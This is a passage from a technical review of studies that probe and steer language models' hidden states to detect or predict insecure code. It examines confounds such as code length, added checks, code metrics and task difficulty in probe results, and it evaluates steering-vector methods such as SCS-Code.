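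That later version, from October 2026, uses only C, so differences between programming languages can't explain its results. Its main collection has 1,618 pairs, and it covers eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The probes again separated most weakness types well (AUCs of at least 0.9) but did much worse when both types were similar memory errors (0.58 to 0.72). A probe that recognises kinds of code would produce these results.

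The contrast between the two tasks comes partly from the data. Functions with different weakness types usually do different things, while a vulnerable function and its fix share nearly all their text. The team also split the data by pair rather than by project, so the weakness-type probes may have benefited from detecting projects where one type is common.

### Why pairs are easier than single functions

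Melo and colleagues also computed a vulnerability direction for each layer. They subtracted the average hidden state of the fixed functions, *s̄*, from that of the vulnerable ones, *v̄*, and scaled the result to length 1:

*d* = (*v̄* − *s̄*) / ‖*v̄* − *s̄*‖

A new pair counts as correctly ordered if (*v* − *s*) · *d* is positive, which means that the vulnerable version lies further along the direction than its fix. By this test, 87 to 88% of pairs were correctly ordered for Qwen2.5-7B, and the direction barely changed from layer 3 to layer 23. The other models averaged about 83 to 86%, and results were similar on two more collections of C code. But when the direction is used to classify single functions, the rufimelo99 repository reports an AUC of only about 0.50.

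A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose that functions' scores along the direction vary with a standard deviation of 1, mostly because the functions do different things, and that a flaw adds 0.2 to the score. Most of this variation cancels between two versions of the same function, and the remaining noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then

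correctly ordered pairs = Φ(0.2 / 0.17) = Φ(1.18) ≈ 88%

AUC = Φ(0.2 / √(1² + 1²)) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For the AUC, the 0.2 from the flaw has to stand out against the variation between two unrelated functions. Even the best cut-off would label only 54% of single functions correctly. Thick-soled shoes have a similar effect on height. They make everyone taller than they are barefoot, but nobody could pick out the people wearing them in a crowd by height alone.

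The 88% therefore measures how consistent the difference is, but a consistent difference can be tiny or unrelated to security. If developers usually added a comment when they edited a function, a direction that responded to comments would order most pairs correctly. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general. To test this, researchers would need pairs from edits unrelated to security, such as refactoring, in which developers reorganise code without changing what it does. Melo and colleagues found little suitable data, and the one refactoring collection they mention is in C++ and has 16 examples.

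One suggested use of the probe's direction is code review, where every proposed change comes with a before and an after. That could work, but if the direction mostly responds to editing, a review based on it would approve almost any change.

### Length and added code

In Melo and colleagues' main collection, the vulnerable code is 20% longer on average than the fixed code. The team subtracted the part of each hidden state that they could predict from code length, then retrained the probes. Each model's best AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.66, so length does not explain how well these probes judge single functions.

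Cichoń and Dmitruk found the opposite pattern in their 1,000 test pairs, where the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time. The two collections may differ less than this suggests, since a few large deletions can raise the average length of vulnerable code even if most fixes add lines. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, a rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable gets 87.5% of pairs right, which is better than any of their probes did on 67 models.

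To test whether the probes were measuring length, the researchers grouped the pairs by how much the two versions differed in length and compared the probes with the classifier that only counts words and symbols.

| Pairs | Number | Probes | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 78% (median) | 64% |
| Lengths differ by 5 to 20% | 319 | 80 to 89% | 85% |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 85% | about 85% |
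| Vulnerable version is longer, by any amount | 125 | 55% (median) | 45% |

The vulnerable version was longer in only 125 of all 1,000 pairs, so the fixed version must have been longer in at least 439 (78%) of the 564 pairs of similar length. Always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one would do as well on those pairs as the typical probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk take the typical probe's 78% accuracy as evidence that the probes use something other than length, but they report 50% accuracy for length on these pairs, which does not fit their own counts.

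The 125 pairs with a longer vulnerable version provide better evidence. A probe that only measured length would get all of them wrong, while the typical probe got 55% right. If the fixed version were longer in half of all pairs instead of seven eighths, length would not help. With the same accuracy on each kind of pair, the probes would then score roughly 70% and the word counts about 61%. These estimates are rough because 125 pairs is a small sample. Still, the hidden states seem to contain some information beyond length and vocabulary, though much less than the original figure of about 81% suggests.

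The low score on those 125 pairs also suggests that the probes may be detecting added code. Most fixes in the training data add code, often an extra check, and the probes do much worse when developers fix a flaw by deleting code.

### Counting variables and loops

Since the 1970s, software engineers have used simple measurements called code metrics to describe how large or complicated a program is. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 of these metrics, such as the number of loops, local variables and pointer operations. They compared it with five language models that they had fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. They used the full PrimeVul collection of about 225,000 functions, of which 2.7% are vulnerable.

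They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of its warnings that are right) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The metrics classifier scored 20.3%. The best language model, UniXcoder, scored 20.7%, and the other four scored between 17.1 and 19.5%. Random guessing gives 4.4%. A classifier that used only the number of local variables got more than 90% of the score achieved with all 23 metrics.

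Two detectors can have the same score and work differently, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for signs that the language models relied on information similar to the metrics. They could estimate most of the metrics from the models' hidden states with linear regression. They also appended the 23 metrics to each model's hidden states at the second-to-last layer and retrained only the final classifier. This changed F1 by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, so the metrics seem to have added nothing useful to those hidden states.

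The team then took real edits from each function's history and compared how much each edit changed the metrics with how much it changed a model's prediction. In the three smaller models, changes in the metrics accounted for 25 to 42% of the variation in how the predictions changed. In the two larger ones, with about 7 billion parameters, they accounted for almost none. Weissberg and colleagues call the smaller models' dependence on the metrics causal. The test doesn't fully establish that, because a real edit also changes what the code does, and the model may have responded to that instead. It is also unclear whether the finding extends to the newer and mostly larger models in the probe studies.

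Complexity and added code are shortcuts that fail on different tests. The models' predictions generally rose with the complexity metrics, and a detector can do fairly well across a whole collection by flagging complicated functions. It will fail on paired versions of the same function, because both are about equally complicated. A detector that treats extra code as a sign of safety can do well on that test, but it may mark long, complicated functions as safe when they are vulnerable. Researchers need both tests, since a detector that did well on both would be unlikely to depend on either shortcut.

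*False Sense of Security* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that detect malicious requests. Simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as the probes, and controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and typical ways of phrasing instructions.

### Sparse autoencoders and Java bugs

The weights of an ordinary probe are hard to interpret, so a shortcut can go unnoticed. A sparse autoencoder may make shortcuts easier to spot. It is a second network that turns each hidden state *x* into a much longer list *c*, in which almost all the numbers are zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

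*c* = σ(*Mx* + *b*), *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to keep the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² small, with a penalty for non-zero numbers in *c*. Each number in *c*, called a feature, is meant to represent one recognisable property of the text.

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, applied existing sparse autoencoders to two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They selected the features that differed most between buggy and repaired Java functions and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. With Gemma 2B, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on the GitBug-Java collection and 0.67 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with inserted bugs. With GPT-2 Small, it reached 0.76 on Defects4J, a collection from 17 open-source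 projects. The team reports that these results beat three fine-tuned language models.

A detector that flags every function would also get an F1 of 0.67, because half of the functions are buggy. The 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions, a fifth of the data from the 90 GitBug-Java bugs that fit the study. The team also tried many combinations of layers and features, which makes a high score by luck more likely. They split the data at random, so functions from the same project could be in both the training set and the test set. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, the scores sometimes fell considerably.

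The study is also about bugs in general. An attacker could hardly exploit one of its examples, a function that adds an unnecessary slash to a database address when the database has no name. Melo, Mamede and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns, such as how often certain tokens occur. They cite research that found similarly interpretable features in networks with random weights.

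Sparse autoencoders don't generally produce better probes either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse-autoencoder probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks. They used validation data to choose the best probe for each task, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Including the sparse-autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average test score. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, these probes often did worse than logistic regression.

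Features can still help researchers find a confound, although Kantamneni and colleagues could get similar insights from simpler methods. In the rufimelo99 repository, feature 1797 was studied as a possible vulnerability detector but turned out to detect the programming language. The same analysis found 12,588 features that favoured secure code and 3,445 that favoured vulnerable code. Melo interprets this to mean that vulnerable code activates features for defensive code less strongly. That interpretation fits the evidence that Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes detect what a fix adds.

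### Artificial examples and surface style

The bugs in the HumanEval collection are artificial. Such examples are easy to produce in large numbers and have reliable labels, but the person or program inserting the flaws may have a recognisable style, which a probe can learn. Testing the probe on a whole batch of generated examples left out of training would reveal this. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes such a test for probes that detect harmful requests rather than insecure code. Classifiers trained on pairs became less accurate when the test examples came from a new category or a new batch. When the cut-off was set to catch 95% of the harmful requests in the original data, they also wrongly blocked between 79.6% and 100% of the prompts in XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

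Another control is to rename variables or rearrange the code without changing what it does. A probe that detects the flaw should give both versions about the same score. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI tools for programming, warns that the accuracy of vulnerability detectors often collapses after simple changes like these.

### What the controls leave standing

The best reply to these objections comes from tests on unfamiliar code. Lbath and Amini found that REVA lost little accuracy on projects absent from its training data, and Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained and tested on separate projects. Wiryadi changed both the projects and the weakness types between training and testing, and the probes still ordered 61 to 67% of pairs correctly, or 62 to 69% with fixes to several functions included. Habits specific to one weakness type therefore can't explain this result. Neither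 language nor purpose can explain it either, because all the code was in Python and both versions of a function do the same job.

Length could still explain part of the probes' results. Wiryadi compared the probes with prompts, but not with word counts or a rule based on length. Four of the five probes used max pooling, and a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher, so these probes may well have picked up on length. Lbath and Amini argue that REVA detects the vulnerability itself because it rarely reverses the labels of a pair. This makes it unlikely that REVA relies only on features that both versions share, but it could still be detecting something that appears in only one version, such as an extra check.

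Defenders of the probes can also argue that looking for checks may not be a shortcut, because in an out-of-bounds read the missing check is often the vulnerability, and a human reviewer would look for it too. But a check only helps if it tests the right value in the right place. A probe that responds to any check would give a good score to a function with ten useless checks and a bad score to one that needs none.

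The best-supported finding is that hidden states represent what kind of code a function contains, which held up in tests within single languages. Weaker evidence suggests that they also represent whether the function is vulnerable. In C, an AUC of about 0.65 for single functions held up under the control for length, and Wiryadi's modest results in Python held up when the weakness type changed. Pair scores of 81 to 88% are poor measures of security knowledge, because length alone can order as many pairs correctly. The F1 of 0.89 on Java bugs is weak evidence because the test was so small.

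To test whether the probes respond to the right checks, researchers could take a vulnerable function and add a check that is as long as the real fix but tests the wrong variable. If the probe's score improved as much as it does after the real fix, the probe would be detecting the presence of a check. If only the real fix improved the score, that would be much stronger evidence that the hidden states represent the flaw.

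## Predicting insecure code before the model writes it

The probes described so far were applied to code that already existed, so they could have been responding to any trace that a flaw or its repair leaves in the text, such as added lines. A stricter test applies a probe to the model's hidden state before the model writes any code. If the probe can predict from the request alone that the model will write exploitable code, the prediction can't depend on those traces. A coding tool could also use the prediction to intervene before the model writes the flaw.

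Researchers give the model a prompt asking for a function and save the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The model then writes the function, and automatic tests check whether it works and whether a known attack succeeds. Finally, they train a probe to predict the test result from the saved hidden state.

The accuracy of such a probe depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt almost always produces the same code, and a probe could in principle predict perfectly whether it will be vulnerable. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce safe code on one run and vulnerable code on another. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same each time, so a probe can at best estimate the probability of vulnerable code.

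Even at temperature 0, a low probe score would not prove that the hidden states lack the information. When the model writes code, it also uses the hidden states of earlier prompt tokens, which a probe on the last token leaves out.

### How one character removed a security check

Sternfeld and colleagues ran this test at temperature 0 on CWEval, the benchmark of short single-function tasks. To get many results from each task, they made small random changes to its prompt. For each token, they made six versions of the prompt with one character replaced, six with three characters replaced, and six with the whole token swapped for a similar one. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, so a typical task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions that asked for nearly the same thing. Three open models (CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B) wrote the code in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

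One task asks for a Python function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. The danger is path traversal. An archive can contain a file named `../../etc/passwd`, which a careless program writes outside the folder, possibly over a system file. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that checked every file name first. In simplified form:

```python
for entry in archive.getmembers():
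    target = os.path.join(folder, entry.name)
    if not is_inside(folder, target):
        raise ValueError("unsafe path")
archive.extractall(folder)
```

The researchers then changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a sentence about what the function should return after an error. With this change, DeepSeek-Coder left out the loop and unpacked everything. It added checks for whether the archive and the folder exist, but neither check stops the attack.

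The "secure" version is also flawed because it compares paths character by character. If the folder is `/srv/data`, it also accepts files in `/srv/data-old`. CWEval's security test did not catch this.

Changes like this one did more harm than good on average, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and changes near the middle of the prompt did the most damage. At most positions, only a few of the 18 changes altered the result. Some changes helped. For example, when the researchers garbled the words "user ID" in one task, Qwen3-Coder added a check on the ID that it had previously left out. The effect persisted when the temperature was raised from 0 to 0.8. With ten samples per prompt, small changes still shifted the success rate on many tasks by more than chance would explain.

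### Input handling and unsafe defaults

The team trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness type if at least 10% of the prompt changes altered the result. Each probe predicted whether the code would both work and resist the attack. AUC averaged about 0.70 for each model but varied widely between weakness types.

Sternfeld and colleagues sorted 18 types of security flaw into two groups. In input-handling flaws, the program passes untrusted input to something sensitive, such as a database or a file path, and the usual fix adds a check or a cleaning step. In the other group, which they call secure defaults, the flaw is a single unsafe choice, such as a weak encryption algorithm or a key that is too short, and the fix replaces that choice.

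The probes' mean AUC was 0.753 for input handling and 0.674 for unsafe defaults. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two groups did not differ (p = 0.009). The probes did best on resource exhaustion (0.857), command injection (0.830) and SQL injection (0.780). They did worst on weak DSA keys (0.584) and signature verification (0.588), where they were not much better than guessing.

The researchers suggest that the model determines the structure of a function before it starts writing, but sets individual parameters only when it reaches them. A path check needs a loop and an error branch, so the plan for it may already be present at the end of the prompt. A key length is one number in a line that otherwise stays the same. The two main exceptions fit this account. Broken AES encryption had the highest score among the unsafe defaults (0.761), and fixing it takes several new statements.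 XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML documents, had the lowest score in the input-handling group (0.640), and fixing it changes only the query and its arguments.

### Broken code or insecure code

A serious weakness of this experiment's label is that it counts code as a failure if it is vulnerable or if it doesn't work, so a probe could score well by predicting broken code. On the unchanged prompts, CodeLlama's C code worked in 15% of attempts and both worked and was secure in 10%, so about 94% of its failures were broken programs. DeepSeek-Coder's Python code worked in 82.7% of attempts and both worked and was secure in 38.7%, so about 28% of its failures were broken programs and the rest worked but had a vulnerability.

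Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the code would work. These probes did about as well, and the gap between the groups remained (p = 0.031). The two sets of probes cover slightly different weakness types, so the table also compares them on the 15 types they share.

| What the probe predicts | Input handling | Unsafe defaults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure, all types | 0.753 | 0.674 | 0.079 |
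| Works, all types | 0.731 | 0.675 | 0.056 |
| Works and is secure, 15 shared types | 0.739 | 0.685 | 0.054 |
| Works, 15 shared types | 0.710 | 0.675 | 0.035 |

On the shared types, adding security to the label raises the input-handling average by only 0.03. More than half of that comes from command injection, where the AUC rises from 0.713 to 0.830. Command injection is therefore the best candidate for a signal specific to security. For most other types, the results are consistent with the probes mainly predicting whether the code would run properly.

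The researchers' explanation, that the model settles code structure early and parameters late, could still be correct. A plan for a function affects both whether it works and whether it is safe, so both might be easier to predict when they depend on structure. But then the gap in predictability would not be evidence that the model has detected a security risk.

A cleaner experiment would leave out the broken programs and train the probe to separate secure working code from insecure working code. The insecure examples could be what *SPLASH* (2026) calls "security hallucinations", programs that pass every functional test but fail at least one security test. Sternfeld and colleagues counted how often a prompt change made working code insecure, but they did not train probes on that distinction.

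### One task at a time

Each probe was trained on some variants of a single task and tested on others. Because all of its prompts were for the same function in the same language, the probe couldn't succeed by recognising that some tasks are harder or that C code fails more often. But the scores are weak evidence of how well a probe would work on a new task. For example, a probe that can tell which typos in a prompt will make an archive extractor insecure might be useless for a login page.

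Another problem is that the random split puts some changes to a token in the training set and other changes to the same token in the test set. In a few cases, nearly all 18 changes to a token altered the result, so a probe could do well on these just by detecting which token was garbled. This shortcut can't explain all of the probe's performance, since for most tokens only a few changes altered the result. Keeping all the changes to a token in the same set would show how much the shortcut contributes.

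The grouping is also open to doubt. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the weakness types by hand, according to how each is usually fixed, and they acknowledge that others still need to verify the result. They introduce the groups to describe where the high and low scores fell. If they chose the groups after seeing the scores, the p-value of 0.009 is too low.

Some of the group assignments are debatable. For example, the unsafe-defaults group includes badly written regular expressions, even though an attacker exploits them by sending input that takes extremely long to process. Moving this flaw would narrow the gap from 0.079 to 0.068, so the pattern doesn't depend on that one decision. But each group has only nine types, so a few such changes could matter.

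### Probing while the model writes

Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing their explanation directly by training probes on hidden states from the middle of generation. If the model sets parameters only late in generation, the scores for unsafe defaults should rise as it writes, while those for input handling should stay about the same.

No published study seems to have run this test. Lbath and Amini, who cite the experiment, probe finished functions. The closest work is *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026). Yan and Yao had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each request ten times at a temperature of 1 and labelled the Python code with CodeQL. They then built 4,260 pairs, each with a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same prompt. With these pairs they trained probes for five weakness types on hidden states averaged over the whole answer. Accuracy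 at the best layer was 71 to 87%.

Both answers in a pair have the same hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a probe there cannot tell them apart. Anything these probes detect must come from the written answer. In that setting, at least, the prompt alone did not determine whether the code would be safe.

Yan and Yao also probed the model's 1,024 attention heads, small units within the layers that move information between tokens. Probes on 960 heads reached at least 65% accuracy for improper certificate validation, but none did for path traversal. In Python, the certificate flaw is often a single setting, `verify=False`, which can be easy to detect in finished code even though Sternfeld and colleagues found this kind of flaw hard to predict. But a probe that averages over the finished code can respond to the word `False` itself. *DeepGuard* (2026) has the same limitation. In its SQL injection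 example, a security score drops sharply at the tokens that join the user's input to the query, after the model has written them.

In the proposed test, a probe that succeeds just before the model writes `False` would show nothing new, because the hidden state the model uses to choose the next token must already make `False` likely. It would be more useful to measure how many tokens earlier the probe can predict the choice.

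### Predicting whether code will work

Researchers have tested prediction from the prompt more thoroughly for ordinary correctness than for security. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 40% of them at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted success with an average AUC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. Each problem appeared only once, so the probe was always tested on problems that were not in its training data.

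Longer problems tend to be harder, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco removed its effect much as Melo and colleagues did with code length, by subtracting from each number in the hidden state what a straight line fitted to the prompt's length *n* predicts:

*r*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ − (*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*n*)

A probe trained on these remainders still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But difficulty can show in other ways. A problem about finding shortest paths in a huge network looks different from one about reversing a word, even if both descriptions are 200 tokens long.

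*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger control, a classifier whose only input is which words the prompt contains. On LiveCodeBench, this classifier predicted the success of two Qwen2.5-Coder models with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.86, while the probes reached 0.90 and 0.91. The wording of the problem was therefore enough to achieve most of the probes' performance. For the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, which solved over three quarters of the tasks, the probes reached AUCs of only 0.67 to 0.71.

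The same team had human difficulty ratings for mathematics contest problems. Hidden states predicted those ratings well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). A probe that predicts failure may be picking up how hard a problem looks more than anything about the answer the model will give.

Scores also fall on more practical programming. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) probed four newer models and kept all answers to a problem in the same set. At the first token of the answer, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.61 to 0.65 on BigCodeBench-Instruct, whose short requests often require software libraries. Security-sensitive code is usually more like the code in BigCodeBench-Instruct, since it deals with files, databases and web requests.

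Klassert also found that moving the probe from the first token of the code to the last raised the AUC on LiveCodeBench by 0.04 to 0.09. Much of the information about whether a solution would work was therefore available at the start, and writing the code added some more. Sternfeld and colleagues want this kind of comparison for security, although Klassert's covers only the beginning and end of the answer.

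An earlier study, *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), is sometimes cited alongside these, but its method, OPENIA, reads tokens the model has already generated. Using the last token, OPENIA judged whether programs were correct with 73 to 79% accuracy on new tasks from the benchmarks it was trained on. When Bui and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another, accuracy fell to between 56 and 69%. For two of the five models, always answering "correct" would have been right more often. The team attributes part of the drop to differences in how the two benchmarks word their prompts.

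### Whether failure and insecurity are the same prediction

A model tends to write broken code when a task is too hard for it, but insecure code often comes from easy tasks. Any current model can write the order lookup with a placeholder, and building the query by joining strings is no easier. A probe that measures difficulty would miss cases like those in the study by Wu and colleagues, where GPT-5.6 Sol could write secure code but did so only when asked.

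Safety and correctness also seem to depend on largely different parts of the network. Yan and Yao switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how this changed the model's preference for safe code over vulnerable code. They then did the same for its preference for working code over broken code, using only safe programs. Of the 32 or 64 heads that mattered most for each preference, between 6 and 39% were the same, depending on the weakness type. However, this experiment measured how the model scores complete programs, so it doesn't show that safety and correctness can be told apart at the end of the prompt.

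Whether a model will write correct code for new contest problems can be predicted from the prompt, even if much of this comes from recognising hard problems. Nobody has shown that insecure code can be predicted in the same way. The closest results mix insecure code with broken code and cover one task at a time, and probes trained only to predict broken code do almost as well.

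## Whether the internal signal affects the code that gets written

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. At the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying the hidden state *h* by a list of weights *u* that belongs to that token. (Most models rescale *h* first, which makes no difference here.) Suppose a model is writing the order lookup and can either use a placeholder or join the email address to the SQL command with a plus sign. Its preference depends on the difference between two scores:

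score(placeholder) − score(plus sign) = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) · *h*

A probe computes *w* · *h* instead. If *w* is perpendicular to *u*₁ − *u*₂, the hidden state can move along *w* from clearly secure to clearly vulnerable without changing the difference between the scores. The probe could therefore be right every time even if the information it detects had no effect on the choice.

Information in earlier layers has more chances to affect the output because later layers can use it, but they may not. For example, a model needs to tell old hashing methods from modern ones to continue an article about stolen passwords. It might represent the same difference while writing a program without using it to choose the code.

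### Two ways to change a hidden state

Researchers can test whether a model uses the signal by changing its hidden states while it runs. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state from one run with the corresponding one from another. For example, they could run a model on a file that uses placeholders and save the hidden state at the last token in layer 10. They would then run it on a nearly identical file that joins strings, insert the saved hidden state at the same place, and let the model continue. If it now writes a placeholder, something in that hidden state affects the choice. The two files have to match closely because the saved state also reflects any other differences between them.

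Steering adds the same direction in every run. Researchers usually compute this steering vector as a difference of means:

*v* = mean of *a* over secure examples − mean of *a* over insecure examples

Here *a* is the hidden state at a chosen layer. This is the vulnerability direction of Melo and colleagues with the sign reversed. While the model writes, the researchers change its hidden state at that layer:

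*a* ← *a* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards insecure code. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so a vector added at layer 10 can persist until the last layer.

### A vector from multiple-choice answers

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, published in March 2026, Maximilian Wendlinger and colleagues introduced a steering method called SCS-Code. They did not take their vector from code that a model was writing. They showed the model a vulnerable snippet and its corrected version, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which one it would choose. The example prompt they published never mentions security. They then added each answer to the prompt in turn and recorded the hidden state at the answer:

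*v* = average of [*a*(prompt + letter of the secure snippet) − *a*(prompt + letter of the insecure snippet)]

Both terms in the subtraction contain the same two snippets, so the effect of the code itself cancels out. The secure snippet is labeled (A) in about half of the prompts, so the effect of the letter cancels out too. The snippets came from a synthetic collection with over 400 pairs per language, but using more than about 50 pairs hardly changed the vector.

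At layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B, the hidden states for secure and insecure answers formed clearly separate groups along the second principal component, the direction of greatest variation after the first. The first component reflects which letter the answer contains. Principal components are computed without security labels, so the difference between secure and insecure answers must be fairly prominent at that layer.

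Wendlinger and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across five models, the similarity between the Python and C++ security vectors ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, and between the Python and Java ones from 0.58 to 0.88. They also built a vector for functional correctness from programs with small bugs. Its similarity to the Python security vector was only 0.02 and 0.09 in two general-purpose Llama models, and 0.19 to 0.44 in three models specialised for code.

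The low values could mean that general-purpose models represent security and correctness separately. They could also mean that these models did not detect the bugs, in which case their correctness vector would be mostly noise. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 in absolute value, close to the 0.02 for Llama-3.1. Checking how often each model picks the working program would help decide between these explanations.

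It is also unclear how much of the security vector represents security. If a model usually picks the corrected snippet, the letter for the vulnerable snippet is an unexpected answer, and the vector may partly represent whether an answer was expected. It may also represent general caution. When the researchers added the vector, multiplied by three, while Llama-3.1 answered a question about planning a local event, the model advised choosing a safe location that complied with regulations. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a steering study on cryptographic code, describes the SCS-Code vectors as coming from "security judgments", but the published prompt asks only for a choice.

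### What the vector did to written code

The researchers first tested whether adding the vector could change the multiple-choice answers. In Llama-3.1 8B, it changed many of them when added at layers 13 to 15, and few when added near the beginning or end of the network. It changed more answers to the insecure snippet than to the secure one, which the team takes as evidence that models are easier to push towards vulnerable code. The model's starting answers might explain this difference, because a model that already picks the secure snippet 80% of the time has four times as many secure answers that could change as insecure ones.

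They then steered six models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python. Unit tests checked whether the code worked, and two static analysers looked for security flaws. The table shows how much of the code both worked and passed the security check.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
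| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the vector raised every model's score, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered the score in four models and left the other two about the same or slightly better. In four of the six, adding the vector changed the score more than subtracting it did, so the finding that models are easier to push towards insecure answers does not carry over to this benchmark.

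Part of the improvement is unrelated to security. In Llama-3.1, steering with the SCS-Code vector raised the share of working code from 75.9% to 78.8%, but the secure share of working code rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%, well within the margin of error. In the other five models, the secure share of working code rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points. The Llama-3.1 result matters because the study's main control, in which random vectors of the same length did not improve the score (49.0%), covered only that model.

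On CWEval, which tests generated programs by attacking them instead of relying on static analysers, four models gained 1.1 to 3.3 points from steering. At three times the normal steering strength, less of Llama-3.1's code worked, and its combined score was slightly lower than without steering. A competing method that forces code to contain approved keywords scored 59.2% with Llama-3.1 on CodeGuard+, compared with 52.9% for steering and 61.6% for the two together.

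### Whether models are "often aware" of their flaws

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that code models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while they write them. To support "often", they would need to count how many insecure programs come with an internal sign of danger. They propose comparing the security vector with the hidden state at every token of multiple generated programs, but they present only one pair of functions. One hashes a password securely, and the other uses MD5, an outdated method that attackers can crack quickly. The tokens most similar to the vector were in the secure function, and the least similar were in the MD5 function. Some tokens will always be the most and least similar, so this example can't show how often the pattern holds or how many secure programs would look insecure by the same measure.

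Timing is also a problem, because the low value at `md5` appears only after the model has written that token. The signal would have to appear earlier to show awareness during writing. Yan and Yao's probes on finished code have the same weakness.

The vector alone can't show whether the signal affects the code either, because it comes from a point where the model has read two finished snippets and an answer. Halfway through writing a function, the model has no second version to compare and no answer, so the same direction could mean something different. The steering results help a little, since the later layers evidently respond to the vector when the model writes code, but they don't establish that the direction was active before anyone added it.

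The team could test the claim directly on several hundred generated programs. They would measure how similar the model's activations are to the vector at the tokens before each flaw, and report how well this similarity separates vulnerable programs from secure ones.

The study also found that the hidden states of vulnerable snippets group by type of flaw, such as memory errors or missing input checks. The comparison included no secure snippets, so it is evidence that the model recognises kinds of code, as in the work of Melo and colleagues, rather than insecurity. It is also unclear where in the model these groups form. Wendlinger and colleagues write that they emerge around layers 20 to 25, but a classifier they trained to tell four types of flaw apart did best at layer 14, with an F1 of 0.72. At layers 20 to 25 it scored 0.44 to 0.48, hardly better than at layer 1 (0.41).

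### The Format-Reliability Gap

Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found in an April 2026 preprint that a model that has just written code with an SQL injection or buffer overflow vulnerability will often name the flaw, explain the danger and write a fix when asked. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it while writing. Sandoval summarises the preprint in *The Format-Reliability Gap* (2026).

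By their account, the model detects the risky pattern in its early layers, but this signal has no effect through the middle of the network. At the final layer, the model's tendency to produce fluent, correctly formatted output outweighs it. The team built a separate steering vector for each type of vulnerability and added it at that layer. In the best case, this reduced insecure output by 74% without further training.

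As with the agents that Sun and colleagues asked to review their own code, the question itself may have prompted the diagnosis.

The success of steering at the final layer also has a simpler explanation. Adding α*v* to the last hidden state changes the score of each token by

α(*u* · *v*)

Apart from the rescaling step, the vector works like a fixed bonus for some tokens and a fixed penalty for others, regardless of context. A bonus for `?` and a penalty for `+` would reduce SQL injection even in a model with no internal signal that code is insecure.

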